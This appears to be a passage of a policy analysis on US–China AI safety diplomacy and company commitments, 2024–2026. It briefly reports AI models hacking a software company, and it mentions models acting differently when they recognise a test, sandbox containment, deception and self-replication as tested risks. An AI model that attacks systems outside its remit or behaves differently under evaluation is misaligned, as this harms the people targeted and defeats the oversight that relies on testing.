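The clearest result of the Biden period came in Peru in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own written account of the meeting. The two presidents did not rule out AI in other parts of nuclear command and control, such as the sensors that detect an attack and the systems that carry information to leaders. Malay Mail (2026) therefore describes the understanding more accurately, as one about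 the decision to fire, than *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, which describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that this short statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because it could expose a difference between China and Russia. Negotiations must therefore have begun before the Geneva meeting, so that meeting can't have been the statement's only source. The understanding changed little for the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already committed it to keeping a human involved in such decisions. The new element was China's public agreement. The understanding included no inspections or other checks, and each side seems unlikely to let the other examine the software in its nuclear forces.

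Sullivan called the understanding "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks. Five months later, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the outcomes modest. The next official round took place in September 2026, more than two years after the one in Geneva.

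### The return to official talks, May–September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on 17 May. But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that the White House had still not formally announced the dialogue when Guo spoke, although Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in remarks.

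Chinese commentators disagreed about what the new talks meant. A Fudan University analysis (2026) described long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising and welcomed a more pragmatic framework for discussing it. According to Asia Times, some Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls and thought this would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If Chinese officials see an offer to talk as a sign of weakness, they have less reason to give anything in return.

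In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first round of AI talks under Trump would come before Xi's visit to Washington. It took place in New York on 20 September as part of trade negotiations. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who is responsible for economic policy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a short report on trade that covers AI in one sentence at the end.

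Unlike the officials who met in Geneva, Bessent and He had direct access to their presidents and a regular reason to meet. But AI safety was now on the same agenda as tariffs, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Either government could make progress on AI incidents conditional on concessions elsewhere, or suspend the talks over an unrelated dispute.

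Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The two governments announced the result in separate texts after Xi's state visit ended on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans wrote that the next exchange would come "by November 2026", and the Chinese wrote "in November 2026".

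The texts differ more noticeably on the name of the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use this term. But the Chinese government wrote "AI" in its own text, as did Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference is probably harmless as long as both governments mean the same thing, but it could matter if one later argued that an accident with an ordinary chatbot was not a "super intelligence" incident.

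A larger gap is the lack of a clear definition of "incident". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found none in the American text, and Berkowitz found it unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. Roytburg mentions that OpenAI's models hacked the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If an American model did the same to a Chinese company, Washington might call it a commercial crime and keep quiet, while Beijing might call it a national security incident and ask why nobody had warned it. The channel can't prevent that dispute until the two governments agree on what to report.

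The September talks also covered military communication. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a memorandum could help if an AI system caused an accident at sea or in the air, but the ministry's one-page statement contained few details.

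### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the plans more fully on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and repeated that they would have a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

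Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, around the time of the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit on 18 and 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi also urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together.

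Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but he gave no details. Opposing global rules is consistent with accepting an arrangement between two countries. But in September he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, so it is hard to infer a settled American policy from his remarks.

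Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported this in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement. The 2024 understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would cover everything from choosing a target to moving supplies, so its exact wording would matter a great deal.

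| Date | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in each government's own account | – |
| May 2026 | – | A government dialogue on AI, announced by China's foreign ministry spokesman and confirmed informally by Trump and Bessent |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel, in separate texts | Trump's statement that neither country wanted to change anything |
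| November 2026 | China's position that AI should always remain under human control | "Joint guardrails", human involvement in military decisions, and an exchange on testing methods |

Some of the most useful promises are in the right-hand column. An official's remark can still guide policy, especially when the official leads the negotiations, but a successor can easily drop it and the other government can deny having agreed to it.

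In 2026, Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control". Roytburg noted that the phrase closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, and treated it as borrowed language. But China had already used almost the same words in its 2023 initiative. The repetition is evidence that China's position was consistent, but not that the talks had changed it.

### How unofficial talks fed into official ones

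Brookings and Tsinghua University have led an unofficial "Track 2" dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019. Scholars and former officials from both countries had been discussing limits on military AI for nearly five years when government officials met in Geneva. At a public event transcribed by Brookings (2025), Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the dialogue, traced it to his conversations with "a very senior leader" in the middle or late 2010s.

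Influence is easiest to trace through people. Fu Ying, the founding head of the Tsinghua centre behind the dialogue, is now a leading figure in CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues argue that she and other well-connected experts spent years preparing the ground for it, using ideas from international discussions. Xue Lan, another CnAISDA leader, advises the State Council. Such people can tell officials which American proposals are serious, and can try out wording without committing their government to it.

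It is harder to establish whether unofficial dialogues influenced particular agreements. The Brookings dialogue and the 2024 nuclear understanding both concern AI and national security, but governments had their own reasons to discuss nuclear weapons. In a similar case, the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR) held an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy in October 2025. Participants agreed that AI creates "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", according to their consensus text (NCUSCR, 2026). A year later Bessent gave his speech on official AI talks to the same organisation. This shows that the organisers had access to a senior official, but not that he drew on the consensus text.

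Politics between the two governments also affects unofficial talks. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who took part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years, said in an interview with Brookings (2026) that the dialogue happens in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He named the wider political relationship as one of the main obstacles. The summary in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) lists AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks among the concerns the two countries share. These were also the two subjects of the scientists' London statement.

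The gap in official talks after 2024 gives a rough idea of what unofficial, or Track 2, meetings can do. Scholars and scientists kept meeting, so the two countries never lost contact on AI altogether, and officials could draw on the experience from those meetings when talks resumed. But the meetings did not restart the official dialogue by themselves, and it resumed only after the two presidents agreed to it.

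### Useful contacts or empty words

Supporters of official talks argue that only such talks have the authority to bring about action in China. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that "it matters to have that kind of green light from the top", even if a dialogue achieves little at first. Chinese laboratories and ministries face legal and political risks when they share safety findings with Americans, so permission from the top may matter more than the text of an agreement. Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which each side offers limited information about incidents, possibly beginning with public facts.

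Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought China and the United States could hold technical exchanges without binding limits on either country. He mentioned tests for loss of control, models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and "sandboxes", the closed environments that developers use to contain a model during testing. Knowing more about these problems would help both governments even if they remained rivals. Tsinghua University has published a similar call for the governments to move quickly, which suggests growing agreement on safety among the leaders of American and Chinese AI laboratories.

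The record modestly supports this case. The Geneva talks exposed a real difference over loss of control, and the two governments reached their nuclear understanding six months later. In 2026 they went from a general promise to an agreed incident channel within about four months. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than friendship between two presidents. It is too early to tell whether he is right.

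Sceptics can point out that these contacts have required little of any government. After the May summit between Trump and Xi, the two sides had signed nothing on AI (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). None of the written US–China commitments from 2024 to 2026 gave either country a way to verify what the other did. American officials also set limits on the talks from the start. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

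James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for AI at this stage. He argued that the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data they would need to negotiate limits. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. His argument explains why the promises are vague, but it also supports much of the sceptics' point, since governments can easily accept a guideline and then ignore it if there is no test of compliance.

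The new AI channel is less clearly defined than the Cold War arrangements that its "red telephone" label evokes. The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline in 1963 by signing a memorandum with an annex on cable routes and equipment. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel has no published technical plan and no list of events that each side must report.

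A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Chinese officials may see a call during a crisis as an attempt to excuse the behaviour that caused it. An AI accident might be easier to discuss because it could happen without either government intending it. But a government that reports a failure reveals a weakness in its own models, and perhaps how it detected the failure.

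In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and finally build a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead started with the alert system. This is easier because warnings don't require inspectors, but each side depends on what the other chooses to report.

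The exchange on testing that Bessent described could go further. If American and Chinese testers ran the same harmless test on a published model, as members of the institutes' network did in 2024, each could check the other's scores without giving access to a secret laboratory. Neither government mentioned such an exchange in the passages announcing the dialogue and the channel in September. Until both put it in writing and name the institutions responsible, it is only something an American official expects.

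## Companies and shared safety commitments, 2018–2026

Governments need help from companies to compare testing methods, because companies control access to unreleased models. In 2018 Ding's main evidence on companies was Andrew Ng's visit to Asilomar. Later that year Baidu, the search company where Ng had worked, joined an American-led group on AI ethics and safety, but it left within two years.

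### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI brings companies together with non-profits and research bodies to work out good practice. When it admitted Baidu as its first Chinese member, it announced that the company's AI leaders would join its working groups, including one on "safety-critical AI". They could therefore expect regular contact with people at American companies, which signing a commitment does not require. Zhang Ya-Qin, then Baidu's president, said that safety, fairness and transparency should not be an "afterthought". He helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023.

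Baidu had left the Partnership by June 2020. The company cited the cost of membership and a weaker financial outlook (Knight, 2020, *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*). The Partnership did not disclose Baidu's dues, but it projected revenue of $8.1 million and had 23 corporate members. Split equally among those members, that revenue would come to about $350,000 each, or roughly 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion.

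Cost is unlikely to have been Baidu's only reason for leaving, although companies do cut small memberships in a bad year. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* gives both Baidu's explanation and the view of experts who thought tension between the United States and China mattered more. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Knight that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. But American trade restrictions on Chinese AI companies had not yet affected Baidu, and the company said it was discussing a renewal. No other Chinese company had joined, so Baidu's departure left the Partnership without a Chinese member.

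### Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments

Companies promised more in the next large arrangement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. In its framework, a company sets the level at which a model's risks become intolerable, explains how it will test for them, and states what it will do if a model's risks exceed that level. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or release the model.

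Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. This is a rare record of a Western invitation, and some evidence that Chinese companies were not simply kept out. Singer does not name the companies or give their reasons for not signing, and he warns against assuming that they had no interest.

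MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the commitments days before the Paris summit. The UK government added the new names to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

| Arrangement | Companies | From mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, before Baidu left | 23 | 1 |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2024 | 6 | 0 |
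| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 | 1 |
| Seoul commitments, February 2025 | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese AI Industry Alliance commitments, December 2024 | 17 | 17 |

At Ding's 23% baseline for companies, four or five of the 20 Seoul signatories would be Chinese. Three were, which is not far short of the baseline and a much higher share than in the founders' letter on weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum is a narrower group of six American companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. Chinese developers can read the Forum's published reports but are not part of this confidential exchange, where a company would be most likely to learn about a rival's near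 miss.

### The frameworks they promised

Safety frameworks were new when the companies promised them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published one by March 2025. The Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had not, nor had the French company Mistral or the American company Inflection. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count as full frameworks.

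If the eight companies without a framework had been chosen at random from the 20, there would have been about a 5% chance that all three Chinese signatories were among them. MiniMax and 01.AI had been signatories for only a few weeks, but this seems a weak excuse because Nvidia and the American start-up Magic joined in the same update and had frameworks.

AI Frontiers reported in autumn 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise. In July 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework from Z.ai.

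Publishing a safety framework does not guarantee that a company will act safely. Reviewers for the Index found that companies rarely give thresholds as numbers, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause. But outsiders can at least criticise a published promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, but they could not score Zhipu because it had not published a framework.

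### A parallel set of Chinese commitments

Seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies signed a text of their own. The AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT and other institutions launched in 2017 under the industry ministry, issued the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) with Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu among the signatories. The companies made six promises:

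- to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team and define "realistic safety risk baselines"
- to have experts attack each model before its release or update, a practice called red-teaming
- to protect training data and users' data
- to secure the hardware and software that run their models, and plan for security incidents
- to tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries
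- to research new dangers, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and publish the findings

Singer found some wording identical to that of the Seoul commitments and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese text. That is probably right, but the Alliance had already addressed loss of control in a draft pledge of 2019, five years before the Seoul summit. Under that draft, which DigiChina translated, members were to make sure that people could supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of losing control.

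The Chinese text's main omission is the red line that companies accepted in Seoul, where they promised to define an intolerable risk and to hold back any model that posed one. Companies that signed the Chinese text promised to set a risk baseline of their own choosing, with no duty to stop. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to show support for AI as a source of growth after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive.

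He also argues that Chinese officials often launch a domestic version of an idea before accepting the foreign one, since Chinese roots give a policy more legitimacy at home. MiniMax and 01.AI fit this pattern, because they signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024 and the Seoul ones in February. The other 14 companies that had signed only the Chinese commitments did not go on to sign the Seoul ones. They had already accepted most of the same duties, so the red lines, the government's preferences and a reluctance to join a Western list are all more plausible reasons for their absence than indifference to safety.

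The Alliance's texts are voluntary but can shape law. According to Singer, its working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the same happened again, the 2024 promises could become law in China while the Seoul ones stayed voluntary. In July 2025 the companies renewed the commitments through CnAISDA, with slightly more on international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek was absent from this second round, according to AI Frontiers.

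### Shanghai AI Lab's framework beside Microsoft's

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the closest Chinese equivalent of a Western safety framework in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark unacceptable risks. These thresholds sort models into green, yellow and red zones, each with its own response.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a useful comparison because Microsoft also tracks specific capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The table uses the first version, from February 2025, which was available when the Shanghai framework came out.

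| Point | Industry Alliance commitments | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Bias, poisoned data, weak infrastructure, uncontrollable agents and robots | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, collusion between AIs | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, advanced autonomy |
| Thresholds | A "realistic" baseline that each company defines | Yellow and red lines | Four levels, from low to critical |
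| Testing | Red-teaming before a release or update | Tests in each risk area | A first screening, then deeper tests of models that show warning signs |
| Response | An incident plan for infrastructure, but no duty to halt a model | Stronger safeguards in the yellow zone, suspension in the red | Safeguards at high or critical risk, and a pause if they are not enough |

The second and third columns resemble each other much more than either resembles the first. Both sort models by dangerous capability, and both end in a halt. The Shanghai list is longer and includes manipulation and collusion, which Microsoft does not track as separate capabilities.

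The two texts differ more in whom they bind. Microsoft wrote rules for its own models, so readers can hold the company to them. Shanghai AI Lab is mainly a research institute, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are free to ignore its framework.

The Lab also used the framework to test about 20 Chinese and Western models in July 2025, and found none over a red line. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs". According to AI Frontiers, the Lab's researchers used Inspect, the free testing software of Britain's AI safety institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the work with more detailed tests in five areas, including hacking, strategic deception and self-replication.

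The frameworks and the software were public, so none of this required contact with a Western company, though some of the convergence may have come through Concordia AI's staff.

Chinese officials also have domestic reasons to want such a system. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier safety frameworks suit China's existing approach to emergencies, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery. Tests before release would provide the warning, and developers would carry out pre-planned responses as the danger rose. If officials accepted this argument, the Chinese government might itself require companies to adopt frameworks much like Western ones.

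### What disclosure ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, whose conference and grants Ding used for the counts, now grades companies on safety twice a year. For the July 2026 Index, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The Institute averaged the grades into a score on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an A+ is 4.3.

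| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

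The Chinese company Z.ai answered an American non-profit's long questionnaire about its own internal practices, which is itself a form of engagement. It was the only one of three Chinese companies to reply, compared with four of six Western ones, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

The two middle columns explain much of the Chinese companies' low ranking. The risk assessment grade depends on what a company publishes about its tests for dangerous abilities and about outside testers, and all three Chinese companies failed. The current harms grade depends partly on how models perform in public safety tests. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better there than Meta and xAI, and Alibaba's results were stronger than reviewers had expected.

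A low score may therefore mean that a company does little testing, or that it tests but publishes little. The Institute admits that it often cannot tell which. A company that reports to a regulator, or documents its work only in Chinese, is likely to score lower than one that publishes long reports in English. The Institute tried to reduce this bias by briefing reviewers on Chinese law, and the seven reviewers included Zeng Yi, but they still could not assess test results that a company had not disclosed.

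The Index is also partly circular as evidence on engagement. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing are about joining outside arrangements:

- the Seoul commitments
- the European Union's code of practice
- a G7 reporting scheme
- a 2025 statement on superintelligence
- the Institute's own survey

Chinese companies lose points for not joining shared safety commitments, so citing their low scores as further evidence of low engagement would count the same fact twice.

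Some Chinese testing is almost invisible in a rating of this kind. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding describes how CAICT tests models with the Industry Alliance, which helps to bring companies in. Most of the published results do not name the model. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also means that neither a foreign developer nor a Chinese customer can tell which model failed.

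Testing models directly avoids part of the problem, because every company faces the same tests and a well-written policy doesn't improve its results. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and tests their models for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

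Visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference attributed the silence to how Chinese laboratories view safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading laboratories generally treat it as a legal duty rather than a research priority of their own. Since Chinese rules still focus on content, a company that does only what the law requires will do little about catastrophic misuse. Several people at the conference said American chip controls had left laboratories with too little computing power for safety tests. This complaint is partly justified for tests of AI agents, which need a lot of computing power, but a company that treats safety only as a legal duty would not necessarily use extra chips for it.

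### Access bans and copied models

While Chinese and Western safety documents were becoming more alike, American AI companies were closing their products to Chinese customers. OpenAI had never officially offered its models in mainland China, but many developers there used them anyway. In July 2024 it began blocking their access. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused service to any company more than half owned by organisations in China or other unsupported countries. The rule applied wherever the company operated, so a Chinese-owned start-up in Singapore lost access even if it had no office in China.

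Distillation has caused an even sharper dispute. A developer distills a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By September it had accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its models more than 150 million times, according to Winzheng's *Anthropic Publishes 154-Page Threat Report* (2026).

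Anthropic competes with these companies and has lobbied for tighter chip controls, so it stands to benefit from the accusation. But it also has account records that outsiders lack. It argues that distillation is a safety problem because the copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

The quarrel makes safety work harder. Researchers looking for a model's weaknesses send it thousands of automated questions, often from several accounts and often about forbidden subjects, which can look like distillation or an attack to the company's security staff. The number of queries would usually distinguish testing from these, since a test of 2,000 questions repeated ten times needs only 20,000 queries. A Chinese laboratory could also ask for permission first, but under Anthropic's ownership rule most would not qualify as customers.

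According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its new model Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of its release, and later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model. An American company that wanted to show an unreleased model to Chinese testers would now have to worry about US government restrictions as well as its trade secrets.

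### Testing each other's models separately

Chinese and Western testers examine each other's models separately. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have tested American models. CAISI, the renamed US AI safety institute, assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, using its own tests and Z.ai's published results. In these cases, no Chinese developer ran a test with a Western developer or exchanged confidential findings with one.

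Separate tests can still reveal a lot, especially about Chinese models that anyone can download. They reveal less about American models, which outsiders can usually reach only through the company's service. They also leave disagreements unresolved. If CAISI found a weakness in GLM-5.2 that Z.ai's staff could not reproduce, the two would need to compare their prompts and settings to learn who was right.

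In March 2026 Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab became chair of a group whose vice-chairs come from state bodies including CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At its first meeting he called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, Concordia AI reported. Companies would have a commercial reason to support this, because they would not have to repeat the same test in each country, but each side would first have to trust the other's laboratories. Chinese contacts told the Asia Society that the gesture they most wanted from Washington was the removal of Chinese organisations from the Entity List. Zhipu was added to the list eight months after it signed in Seoul and remains on it.

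In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each call applies only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Chinese developers would have to help negotiate those terms, but the Frontier Model Forum, where the American companies already discuss such matters, was set up without Chinese companies.
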